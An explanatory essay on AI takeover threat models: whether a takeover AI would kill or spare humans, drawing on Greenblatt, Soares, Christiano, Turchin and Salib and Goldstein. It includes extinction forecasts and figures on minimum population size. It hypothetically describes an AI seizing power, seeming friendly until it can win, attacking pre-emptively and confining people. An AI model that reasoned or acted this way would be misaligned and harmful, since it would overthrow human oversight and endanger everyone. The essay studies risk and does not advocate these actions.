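Whether an AI that cares slightly about people would spare them also depends on the form its caring takes. A reader of Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI that loses 1 point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. On Ord's figures, this AI would delay its industry by no more than about 20 minutes to save everyone, though the reader expects it to slow down enough to avoid killing anyone. A month's delay would lose it at least 17 billion stars, or 17 trillion points, while killing all 8 billion people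 would lose it only 8 billion points. If the AI were instead willing to give up a fixed share of everything it had to save people, such as a billionth, it could wait five years. Christiano's argument works for an AI that cares in this second way, but not for the reader's AI, which also cares slightly about people and would still let them die.

Soares gives a different answer. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expects such an AI to build an improved copy of what it likes. He compares it to people who want to preserve nature but also want to end the suffering of wild animals. With enough power, they might change nature so much that little of the original was left. If an AI replaced us with such a copy, Soares would count that as killing us.

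He and Yudkowsky take this further in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, where they suppose that an AI devotes a millionth or a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or decide that nematode worms count as people and build a paradise for them. They offer these as illustrations rather than predictions of how the AI's other preferences would distort its preference for giving people what they want.

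This is a good reason to doubt that slight caring would lead to a good life for humans, but a weaker reason to expect extinction, because people are still alive in several of the examples. If some people survived a takeover, slight caring could explain their survival at least as well as their usefulness could. Machines would make human work less valuable over time, whereas an AI that set aside a fixed share of its resources for people would have more to support them with as it grew.

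An AI might also have slight practical reasons to spare people. In the thread under his post, Soares explained that he had only meant to say why a completely indifferent AI would kill us. The commenter who had the idea of superintelligent guards replied that this sets aside slight caring but overlooks practical reasons. An AI that placed no value on people might still want to trade with them or study them, and it might be unsure how other powerful beings would react if it killed them. The commenter added that the post also responds to people who say leaving us alone would take few resources, and those people can appeal to weak practical reasons too. If sparing people takes a billionth of the AI's resources or less, such reasons could be enough.

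The commenter is right about this, and Ord's work shows how weak an AI's reasons for keeping people could be and still be enough. Writing about humanity's future in *The precipice*, Ord (2020) argues against rushing to settle space, because what matters is the share of galaxies lost to delay, which is tiny. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it made humanity's ships faster by 1 part in 5 billion. By the same reasoning, an AI should accept a month's delay if keeping people improved its prospects by more than 1 part in 60 billion.

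An AI that wanted people only for study could settle for a small group, so its scientific interest might be enough reason to maintain a shelter for them but not to preserve the planet. Even slight practical reasons for killing people, including any danger they posed, would also weigh against sparing them.

### When the price goes up

These low figures all apply to a patient AI that wants as much of the universe as it can get. An AI that cares more about the near future would lose much more by waiting. At a discount rate of 5% a year, ordinary for a human investor, it would lose about 0.4% of everything it hopes to gain from a month's delay. That is more than 200 million times the loss from receding galaxies. Greenblatt thinks an AI that cares only slightly about humans may not spare them if a month's delay loses it more than a millionth of what it hopes to gain, and a discount rate of only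 about 0.001% a year would produce a loss that large. He adds that impatient AIs would be less likely to attempt a takeover, because they would gain less from a distant future and would be more willing to make deals with humans.

An AI that wanted the Earth in particular would also give up a lot by sparing humans. Christiano's example is an AI that cares about turning this planet into a giant data centre and would not accept the rest of the universe as a substitute.

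In a race between AIs, even a short delay could put one far behind. Suppose two AIs start with equal industries that double every week, and one pauses for a month to protect people. Its rival's industry ends up about 20 times as large, and its own share of the total falls from 50% to less than 5%. If their industries doubled once a year instead, its share would fall only to about 48.6%, which is still nearly 3% less than it would have had. Christiano considers this kind of competition the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares doubts there would be a long struggle over resources, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly.

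Forethought gives some reason to think a lead could last. If growth keeps speeding up, the leader grows faster than its rivals and could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space. But those behind can often catch up by copying, and Forethought leaves open whether the leader could take nearly everything. Its analysis is about countries and companies, so it may not apply to AIs. If all the AIs agreed to wait the same month, none would lose any of its share, but they might not trust each other enough to make or keep such an agreement.

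An AI might also care slightly about people but never get round to sparing them. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are very bad at pursuing small aims that need few resources but are unrelated to their main work, partly because arranging such things takes effort. He thinks an AI in charge of a huge industrial expansion might do better, and he considers this kind of neglect possible but unlikely. It would be most dangerous early on, when the AI was busiest. If industry were doubling every month and the AI didn't deal with the heat until the Earth had warmed by 0.7°C, it would have only a few months to act.

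## Would an AI remove humans because they are dangerous to it?

An AI with almost nothing to gain from people's land and energy might still kill them to protect itself. People could switch it off, fight to regain control or build a rival AI. Turchin thinks these dangers would matter most to a young AI, one that has started to improve itself but isn't yet superintelligent. He claims that being shut down would be a billion times worse for it than going without the atoms in human bodies. He doesn't derive the figure, but the comparison makes sense because an AI that is shut down loses everything it was trying to achieve.

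### Killing people or guarding them

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be able to challenge the first even if they couldn't. The first AI could try to monitor everyone forever, but the monitoring would have to keep working while clever people looked for ways around it. Soares thinks killing humans would be much easier.

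The risk of leaving people alive depends on whether the monitoring improves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of evading it and building a rival. Over 10,000 years, the chance that they succeed at least once is about 63%. But if the yearly chance halves every decade, the total never exceeds about 0.2%, and half of that falls in the first ten years.

A mature AI could probably spare the resources to monitor humans very well. The commenter who suggested several superintelligent guards for each person says the guards could also run people's housing and local machinery. They would be copies of systems the AI already used everywhere else. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use far less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of serious trouble from humans far below one in a billion.

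Neither of them shows a calculation, but the claim is plausible. Training an advanced AI takes a huge number of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. An AI that controlled the chip factories and power stations could prevent most attempts to train another one without watching what each person did. So Soares gives a good reason to expect a secure AI to take away people's freedom, but a weaker reason to expect it to kill them. An AI that had only just taken over, however, might not yet have guards or full control of the chips.

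### Why a weaker AI could kill more people

Christiano thinks a very powerful AI would gain negligible security by killing people. But a weak AI might find that killing most people is the easiest way to win, or the only way to make sure they can't harm it. It might also threaten people to make them back down, and then carry out the threats.

Greenblatt makes a similar point in his notes for Redwood Research. A less powerful AI would find it harder to make victory almost certain without killing more people. If its takeover gave it most of the power but not all, killing most of the survivors could also help it stay in control. Failed takeover attempts by earlier AIs could add to the deaths. He thinks the takeover itself could kill most of humanity or almost nobody.

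Greenblatt doubts that an AI's slight concern for people would prevent many of these deaths. Suppose an AI would give up a billionth of everything it hoped to gain to spare humanity. It would be willing to delay its industry, but it would still kill everyone if that raised its chance of taking over by one in a million. The fact that sparing people would take few of the AI's resources therefore protects them much less during a takeover than after one.

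A weak AI is also less able to kill everyone and more likely to need human workers. It could endanger most people's lives more than a stronger AI would, without being more likely to cause human extinction.

Conflict between AIs makes the risk worse, because each AI has to worry about rivals much stronger than people. It might seize resources that people need, or attack people because they work for the other side. Greenblatt adds that having more rogue AIs makes it more likely that at least one would benefit from mass deaths. If, for illustration, each of 20 AIs independently had a 5% chance of benefiting, the chance that at least one would benefit is 64%. Turchin concedes that his letter would mostly fail to work on AIs at war with each other.

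AIs might be better than people at ending such wars. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) suggests that advanced AIs could make binding promises to each other in ways that humans can't. Peace between them would remove one reason to kill people, but people might have no part in the agreement and no way to enforce it.

### Reasons to hold back

Violence would also be dangerous for the AI. Turchin argues that any attempt at mass killing would greatly increase human resistance and the chance that people shut the AI down. People might also notice that an AI was inclined to violence and stop it early. He suggests that the AI instead make itself indestructible, since it would then have no need to kill anyone. Until then, it could trade for what it wanted, for example by selling treatments for ageing. Greenblatt thinks an AI might kill fewer people to keep human allies during a transition.

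These are good reasons for an AI not to start a long or uncertain fight. They are less reassuring if it can win quickly, because killing people would end their resistance, and they give the AI a reason to seem friendly until it can win. Turchin's plan also depends on people leaving the AI alone while it makes itself indestructible. If people understood what it was doing, they would have a strong reason to stop it before it finished.

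### What makes a bargain fail

A fight would destroy things that both sides want, so they could do better by making a deal. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) applies a standard model of war between countries to AIs and humans. Each side has some chance of winning everything, but fighting destroys part of it. If *p* is the AI's chance of winning and *d* is the share that war destroys, the AI can expect *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting and humans can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Both sides do better than in a war if they agree on a split in which

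*p*(1 − *d*) < the AI's share < *p*(1 − *d*) + *d*

If each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys 20% of what is at stake, each can expect 40% from fighting, so both would do better with any split that gives each of them more than that. If the AI's chance of winning is 90%, it can expect 72% and humans can expect 8%. A deal could still leave both better off, but humans might get little more than 8%.

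No deal will satisfy both sides if they are too optimistic about winning. Suppose the AI thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, while humans think they have a 70% chance. The AI will want at least 64% and humans will want at least 56%, which adds up to more than 100%. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between AIs and humans because AI abilities are hard to measure, there has never been a war of this kind to learn from, and many people may refuse to believe that an AI could beat them. Each side could also bluff.

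A deal can fail even when both sides agree about the odds of winning a war, if those odds are about to change. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, and humans have a 70% chance of winning now but will have only a 10% chance once the AI has improved. Humans can expect 56% of the total if they fight now. If they wait, the AI can threaten a war that would leave them an expected 8%. The AI can expect only 24% from a war today, so it would prefer to promise humans 60% forever. But nobody could hold it to that promise once it was stronger. Humans therefore have a reason to shut it down now, and an AI that foresees this has a reason to attack first.

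The same reasoning applies in reverse if the AI is more powerful than people but expects them to build a rival. People might promise not to, and most might mean it, but the AI couldn't be sure that every later generation would keep the promise.

Some deals would also change the balance of power. If an AI accepted an off switch, humans could then break every other promise they had made to it. Letting the AI improve itself would give it the same advantage over humans. Goldstein thinks compromise would be unusually hard in both cases.

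He also doubts that a war would stay limited. Human armies sometimes respect obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or a ban on poison gas, partly because each side can retaliate in kind if the other violates them. An AI may have no civilians or cities for humans to spare in return, and its data centres may be in human cities.

### When attacking looks safer than peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use a simple game to show how humans and an AI could end up fighting even though both would prefer peace. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. A human attack includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking complete control of it. An AI attack is anything that might stop humans from pursuing their own goals, so it could leave people alive but powerless. Both sides try to make their victory permanent, because a defeated enemy could recover and strike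 back.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for humans. So both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each. (Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.)

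Only the ranking of the payoffs matters. If a surprise attack were worth only 2,500 to the AI because the war would wreck factories it needed, it would do better to leave humans alone for as long as it expected them to do the same. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit, but they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

A contract not to fight wouldn't help, since the winner could destroy the courts. A legal right not to be shut down might help, but only for some payoffs. In the paper's example, this right moves 1,500 units from humans to the AI when humans make it work for them and it obeys. The AI gets 1,500 by obeying, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such transfer would work. The AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, which would leave humans with less than 2,999. Humans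 would then do better to ignore the AI in the hope of getting 3,000, and the AI would attack.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. Humans and AIs could then make many small trades, each worth 3 units to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side would have earned more than the 5,000 units it could get from a surprise attack.

They say that if future trades count for less than present ones, it will take more trades to reach this point. That is true only if the discount is small. If the value of a trade falls by a fraction *x* each round, all future trades together are worth 3/*x*, which is more than 5,000 only if *x* is below 0.06%. A chance that trade will end has the same effect, so if there is more than about a 1 in 1,667 chance each round that the AI will stop needing anything from people, it does better by attacking.

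Salib and Goldstein note that trade also fails to prevent conflict if both sides know when the trade will end. In the last round, there are no future trades to protect, so both sides attack. Each side therefore has a reason to attack one round earlier, and so on back to the first round. An AI that expects machines to replace human workers within three years can roughly predict when the last round will be.

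They support their proposal with evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have traded for centuries have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging for a period when humans and AIs both have something to sell, but they provide little evidence about what happens when one side no longer needs the other.

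Salib and Goldstein expect that period to be long. An AI could ignore the losses and risks of war only if it could win with few resources, with almost no risk, and before people could destroy what it wanted. That is a good reason to think an AI might never attempt a takeover. But once an AI has taken over, most of those losses and risks are behind it, and killing the defeated population might add much smaller ones.

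### Three stages

The danger that people pose is the term *D* in the sum *V(t)*, the net value to an AI of keeping humans alive. *V(t)* leaves out the losses the AI would expect from trying to kill them, including those from a failed attack. An AI would therefore gain by killing people only if *V(t)* were negative by more than those losses.

Suppose an AI passes through three stages after it takes over. At first it depends on human workers. Then it can survive without them, but they could still overthrow it. Finally it is secure and rich. The numbers below are invented, and each includes whatever the AI expects in later stages.

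| | Dependent | Independent but insecure | Secure and rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human services | +100 | +3 | 0 |
| Option value and outside rewards | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Upkeep, matter and habitat | −5 | −2 | −0.1 |
| Danger from humans | −20 | −20 | −0.1 |
| **Net value of keeping people** | **+76** | **−18** | **+0.8** |

In the first stage, people are dangerous to the AI, but it needs them. That need protects the workforce and the people who support it, but not necessarily everyone else. In the third stage, people do nothing useful, but the slight chance that the AI will need them, or that someone will reward it for sparing them, outweighs the even smaller downside of keeping them.

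In the second stage, people are as dangerous as before, but the AI no longer needs their work. If it would lose 8 units by killing them, it is 10 units better off without them. It would kill them even though it would have preferred to keep them earlier and would have had a reason to keep them later.

An AI could have reason to remove people even if they were unlikely to defeat it. If the AI's whole future is worth 1,000 units, a danger of 20 units from leaving people alone is a 2% chance that they ruin that future. A loss of 8 units from attacking them is a 0.8% chance that the attack ruins it. If the attack had a 3% chance of ruining it, the expected loss would be 30 units, and the AI would do better to leave people alone. So resistance can save people if it makes attacking them riskier for the AI than living with them.

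The AI might also let people live if it could guard them. Suppose it can use 3 units on supervision that reduces the danger from 20 to 5. The net value of keeping people then rises from −18 to −6. Killing them would still have a net value of −8, which is now 2 units worse than keeping them. But an insecure AI might not be able to build such a system in time, and people would have a reason to rebel before it was finished.

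Turchin hopes that the possibility of being in a simulation will restrain an AI at this stage, since young AIs are simpler to simulate and their behaviour is more worth testing. If that is right, outside rewards would be larger in the second stage than the table assumes. But they would have to be very large to restrain an AI that thought it had a 2% chance of losing everything.

The third stage is less certain than the table suggests. The benefits and costs of keeping people could both be a million times smaller without changing the result. But a richer AI has more to lose, so for that result to hold, the chance of people harming it must fall faster than its wealth grows. If the danger were 2 units instead of 0.1, the sum would be −1.1, and the AI might kill people if doing so cost less than 1.1 units.

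An AI might also skip the second stage if it gained firm control while it still needed human workers, as Cotra thinks it could. Suppose the danger from humans had fallen to 1 unit by the time their services fell to 3. The sum would then be +1, so the AI would have no reason to kill them. People would be safest from extinction if they became harmless while the AI still needed them, but by then they would have given up their best chance of regaining control.

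## What chances do forecasters give humans after an AI takeover?

Few people have estimated how many humans would survive an AI takeover. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about 50% of people alive today, averaged over possible outcomes, and that the chance of extinction is about 25%. Because the 50% is an average, he could think that most takeovers would kill either nearly everyone or almost nobody.

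### What Greenblatt counts as death

Greenblatt leaves out cases where AIs gain power by making and mostly honoring deals with humans, and cases where digital copies of people hold much of the power. He defines extinction as a takeover leading to the death of every human within 300 years. If an AI kept human workers for 50 years and then let them die out, that would count as extinction. If it later created new humans with no connection to today's, they wouldn't count as survivors.

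His definition of death is also unusual. He would count someone as dead if an AI rewired their brain to approve of the AI, and he counts an uploaded person as alive if they agreed to the upload or would be fine with it on reflection. So his survivors could include uploads in a world with no biological humans, and his extinction figure could include worlds full of people whose bodies are alive but whose minds an AI has changed beyond recognition. He says that counting every upload without informed consent as a death wouldn't change his numbers much.

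### How the estimate adds up

The largest part of the estimate is industrial expansion, which Greenblatt thinks would kill everyone unless the AI had some motive to keep people alive. He gives about an 85% chance that it has at least a slight motive, and about a 20% chance that a slight motive isn't enough, for instance because the AI is impatient or in a race. The chance that the motive exists and is enough is then

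0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

or roughly 70%. He also gives a 30% chance that the AI has a much stronger motive, which lowers the 20% to about 15% and raises the result to 72%. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly, which helps a little more.

He estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. The 15% equals the chance that the AI has no motive to spare people. It would make sense to derive one from the other, but he doesn't say that he did.

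An AI might also want to kill people. Much of its training data is about humans, so it could end up with strange preferences about them, or someone could offer it something in return for harming people as part of a threat. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, partly because an AI that reflected on its preferences would probably care about something less specific than the people who happen to be alive.

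The takeover itself is the third cause of death. His figures here assume that industrial expansion hasn't already caused extinction.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share die; about 30% of people die in expectation |
| Active wish to kill | 4% | 8% chance that many die |
| The takeover itself | 5% | 25% of people die in expectation |

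The extinction figures add up to 24%. If the causes are independent, the total is slightly lower, because more than one of them could apply in the same world:

1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95) ≈ 22.5%

Greenblatt rounds this to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points and brings expected deaths to about 51%.

He doesn't show how he gets the 35%, but his other numbers support it. They imply that, in worlds without extinction, industrial expansion kills about 16% of people on average and the takeover about 21%. If an active wish to kill adds 3%, and each percentage applies only to people who survive the other causes, the total is about 36%.

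Greenblatt's figure for the takeover itself is probably the hardest to defend. In comments under the Redwood Research notes, he says he was moderately persuaded by the fact that human coups usually kill a small share of the population. Several readers object that coup leaders want people to rule over, or need other countries to keep trading with them, and that an AI might need neither. Another reader suggests that an AI could start a nuclear war, which Greenblatt guesses would kill less than 25% of people.

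He also became more pessimistic in the comments, where he now gives a 35% chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity and a 25% chance of something close to extinction. If the 25% also refers only to industrial expansion and nothing else changes, the overall chance of extinction rises to about 32% and expected deaths to about 57% of humanity.

### How much of this depends on usefulness

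Greenblatt's estimate depends very little on people being useful. In it, the AI has a slight motive to spare people, either because it cares about them or because it would get outside rewards for doing so. He mentions usefulness only in a remark about keeping human allies, and he gives no number for it.

When a reader asked how much of the slight motive came from each source, he suggested about 60% from trade and 40% from the AI's own caring, but added that he didn't really know. By trade he means payment from aliens or acausal deals, not buying human labour. He was dividing up the AI's possible reasons for sparing people, and he doesn't estimate how many people would survive because of each one.

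Another of his comments gives a 35% chance that an AI cares enough to use more than one part in 10 billion of its resources on keeping people alive. He gives a 75% chance that trade would provide the same incentive, as long as the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody pays more for a different outcome. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84%, very close to his original 85%. But he accepts that they are correlated. If humans who thought it over wouldn't bother to rescue people in other worlds, that would be evidence against both. The combined chance should therefore be lower, and the conditions on trade lower it further. (Elsewhere in the same thread he puts both sources above 50%, so these numbers are clearly not settled.)

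Leaving out human labour probably makes little difference to Greenblatt's extinction figure, because that figure covers 300 years. Even Lee, who expects machines to need people for much longer than Cotra does, gives a median of 50 years for how long that need will last. The omission could matter more for estimates of deaths during the takeover, because an AI that still needed tens of millions of workers would have to be careful about whom it killed.

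### Why other estimates differ

Christiano gives roughly a 50% chance that a takeover would kill billions of people. Greenblatt's estimate is a similar number, but it is the average share of people who would die. If half of takeovers killed half of humanity and the other half killed nobody, that average would be only 25%. Christiano's number depends mostly on the risk of conflict.

One commenter on Greenblatt's notes follows the same reasoning but gives only a 10–15% chance that an AI would care even a little about keeping people alive. The commenter assigns about 1% to preferences from training, 1% to trade with humans in other worlds, and 5–10% to aliens, for a total of 7–12%, slightly below the overall figure. With the 10–15% estimate, Greenblatt's method gives an extinction risk of 86–91%, assuming everyone dies whenever the AI has no motive to spare them.

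The commenter thinks an AI would care about people in the right way only if its designers had almost solved alignment, in which case there would probably be no takeover. The commenter also thinks aliens would have to be sad about the loss of humans in particular, not satisfied with a trillion happy beings somewhere else. Greenblatt replies to the first point that a small preference for respecting what existing beings want could arise without much effort at alignment, as it does in humans. But humans are only one example, and they evolved in very different conditions from those in which companies train AIs.

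Another reader doubts that trade would save people in a form they would recognise as survival. Buyers might prefer humans kept in a zoo or stored as uploads, and storing uploads would let the AI wait and sell to whichever buyer appeared. Greenblatt replies that scanning everyone would delay an AI about as much as moving them into shelters, so it would have little reason to choose uploads if buyers cared about what people wanted. He agrees that a paused upload that never runs again is dead, but expects an AI to run the uploads if it has any reason to, since this would take few resources.

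A further critic of the notes puts expected deaths at 89%, given a takeover. This critic's overall forecast gives a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny group surviving in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that AI kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. The 89% appears to assume that every takeover falls into the first two groups. If half of humanity dies on average in the middle group, then

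(29 + 8 × 0.5) ÷ (29 + 8) ≈ 89%

But some takeovers might kill hardly anyone. If such takeovers made up 10 of the 63 percentage points, expected deaths given a takeover would be about 70%. The forecast also groups extinction with the survival of a small captive group, so we can't tell from it how likely an AI would be to keep a few people for study or as a reserve.

The critic mainly argues that a takeover would rarely stop halfway. People would resist if the oceans were boiling, so either they would stop the AI early or it would exterminate them to end their resistance. Hospitals, armies and power grids can also hold off a disaster for a long time and then fail together. The critic compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. The point about resistance is good, but the airliner comparison is weaker because a crash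 is over in seconds, whereas an AI could stop killing once the survivors were harmless or when it needed them as workers.

The critic also expects some AIs to be irrational. An AI in a delusional or malicious state might kill people even at great risk to itself, and the prospect of losing galaxies would not deter it. The irrationality Greenblatt considers is mostly neglect.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, according to the summary of their book in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Soares calls the death of literally everyone "the most likely outcome", which is a weaker claim than the book's title. Soares's forecast differs from Greenblatt's mainly because Soares thinks an AI that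 cared slightly about people would replace them with an improved copy, and because he gives less weight to outside rewards.

### Forecasts of extinction alone

Several well-known researchers have estimated the chance of extinction without first assuming a takeover. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts it above 10% within the next decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports estimates of at least 10% from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, who used to work there and at OpenAI. Both gave their estimates in a series of interviews whose makers acknowledge that their sample isn't representative.

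If takeover is the only way AI could cause extinction, then

chance of extinction = chance of takeover × chance of extinction given takeover

With Greenblatt's 25%, Hubinger's number would require more than a 40% chance of takeover within the decade. If extinction were 90% likely after a takeover, just over 11% would be enough. Irving's number can't be combined with Greenblatt's at all, because even a certain takeover would give only a 25% chance of extinction. (People using AI to make weapons could also cause extinction, so the real forecasts may not fit this formula.)

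In September 2026, Christiano described a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). His warning is about disempowerment and doesn't imply that he has changed his mind about how many people would die.

### What the surveys ask

The largest surveys of AI researchers don't separate extinction from disempowerment. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers. The survey asked how likely future progress in AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*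 (2026).

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group invited 19,874 researchers, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580. On the same general question, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, the mean answer from 1,489 people was 18.2%, and 26% of them put the chance at 25% or more.

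A researcher who expects a takeover to leave everyone alive but powerless could give the same answer as one who expects it to kill everyone. Suppose both say 10% and have only takeovers in mind. If the first accepts Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction after a takeover, their overall chance of extinction is 2.5%. If the second puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at 90%, their overall chance is 9%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that people use "doom" to mean several things, but it blurs this distinction itself when it reports the 2023 survey's mean of 14.4% as the risk of extinction.

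Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how AI Impacts framed the question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the survey is. The survey's wording can make a large difference to the answers. Researchers in the 2024 survey gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2098. Who answers also matters. At a public event at Harvard, audience members gave a mean of 50.5% on a slightly altered version of the extinction-or-disempowerment question.

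The Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of AI experts about deaths instead. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's May and June 2026 forecasts for an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years.

| Pace of AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

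These are the experts' medians, and the institute's summary doesn't give the number of respondents. The question is about deaths rather than disempowerment, but it counts the death of 11% of humanity the same as extinction. It would exclude a takeover that killed nobody and might include an engineered plague released by a person. Subtracting these figures from AI Impacts' wouldn't give the chance of surviving without power, because the two surveys had different respondents and covered different events.

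None of these surveys includes a question about how many people would survive an AI takeover, or why. It would help a great deal to ask forecasters how likely extinction is if an AI takes over, and how likely the AI is to keep people because it needs them.

### How far to trust the numbers

No AI takeover has ever happened, so nobody has a track record of predicting what follows one. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, says a 10% chance of extinction within a decade is not unreasonable, but also that nobody knows how to estimate it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, quoted by Scripps News, objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Extinction forecasts are hard to test early enough to learn from the results.

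Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and was sorry that the forum's editors promoted them instead of a better post. He also thinks people should probably act much the same whether extinction after a takeover is 10% or 90% likely, since humans would lose control of their future either way.

His numbers are still useful for finding which assumptions matter most. Doubling the chance that the takeover itself causes extinction, from 5% to 10%, raises his total chance of extinction only from about 23% to 27%. Replacing his 85% chance of a motive to spare people with the commenter's 10–15% raises the total to nearly 90%. So most of the disagreement is about whether an AI would care slightly about people or expect a reward for sparing them, and there is hardly any direct evidence about either.

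## How many humans would be kept, and how long would they last?

An AI that spared some people might keep a few dozen or all eight billion, depending on its reason. The table shows how many people each reason would justify keeping. The workforce figures are from Cotra and Lee, and the others are rough illustrations.

| What the AI keeps | Reason | How many, and who | Likely conditions | What would end it |
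|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce | Physical labour | A few thousand (Cotra) to tens of millions (Lee), plus the people who support them | Close direction, near mines, factories and power lines | Robots that do the work with fewer resources |
| Research sample | Information about evolved minds and societies | Dozens to about 10,000, chosen for variety | Captivity and observation, perhaps experiments | Accurate simulations, or no questions left to study |
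| Breeding reserve | Uses the AI can't yet foresee | Hundreds to tens of thousands, mostly unrelated | A closed habitat with managed births | Records good enough to replace living people |
| Sheltered population | Slight caring, or an outside reward | A few thousand to everyone | Sealed shelters while industry overheats the Earth | Shelter failure, a change in the AI's goals, or no more hope of a reward |
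| Stored bodies and minds | Information, unforeseen uses or an outside reward | A small sample to everyone, with nobody living | Freezers or computer memory | Decay, deletion or revival |

Turchin quotes a Reddit user who compares how an AI might treat people to how people treat animals. The AI might leave people alone like wildlife, killing some when they cause trouble, or keep them as livestock, working animals or pets. The worst case the user finds realistic is an AI that farms people for brain tissue, though it would probably soon find a better source.

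A need for labour could save the most people at first, but it gives an AI no reason to keep a population going. If the AI expected to need workers for only 20 years, it could use the adults already alive and prevent them from having children. Millions of people might survive the takeover, but humanity would still die out within a century. The minimum size of a lasting population matters only if the AI wants people for longer than a lifetime, or if the survivors have to live without the AI's support.

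### The smallest group that could last

A minimum viable population is the smallest group likely to survive inbreeding and bad luck over a chosen period. Scientific American's *An Evolutionary Biologist Imagines the Future Traits of Space Colonists* cites a study of four populations in which infant mortality was roughly twice as high when the parents were first cousins as when they were unrelated. In a small group, bad luck can mean an accident that kills most of the young women, or a run of births that produces nearly all boys.

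Geneticists measure the risk of inbreeding with the effective population size, *Nₑ*. This is the number of breeders in an idealised population that would become inbred at the same rate as the real one. After *G* generations, the average level of inbreeding is

*F = 1 − (1 − 1/(2Nₑ))ᴳ*

On this scale, the child of first cousins scores about 6% and the child of a brother and sister scores 25%.

Conservation biologists often use a rule of thumb called 50/500. An effective size of 50 prevents rapid inbreeding in the short term, and 500 preserves enough variety for a species to adapt in the long term, according to *Estimating the Effective Population Size Across Space and Time*, a study of chimpanzees. An effective size of 50 adds 1% of inbreeding per generation, so after 40 generations, or roughly 1,000 years, inbreeding (*F*) would reach about 33%, higher than for a child of siblings. With 500,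 it would be about 4%. Some researchers want to double both numbers, while others think the original rule is enough, according to *Spatio-Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size*.

The number of people has to be larger than the effective population size, *Nₑ*, because some people are too young or too old to have children and others have none. An uneven sex ratio widens the gap. With *M* men and *W* women, the effective size is at most 4*MW*/(*M* + *W*), so a mining camp of 950 men and 50 women has an effective size of at most 190. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* cites a review of 102 species in which effective size was about a tenth of the full number. At that ratio, an effective size of 500 would require about 5,000 individuals. The same paper cites a separate analysis of 102 vertebrate populations, in which the median minimum viable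 population was 5,816 adults and the mean was 7,316.

### Why the human estimates differ

Most estimates of how many people an isolated population needs to survive come from people planning voyages to other stars, because a ship's crew would have no newcomers for centuries. *World ships* (2020) reviews seven models of such voyages, with proposed founding populations ranging from 80 to 44,000 people. The numbers differ mainly because the modelers had different goals.

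The anthropologist John Moore thought 80 to 150 people in a space crew could avoid inbreeding for a few centuries, but he expected them to return to Earth and find partners there. His simulations of isolated groups all ended in extinction because too few partners of the right age and sex were left, although larger groups lasted longer.

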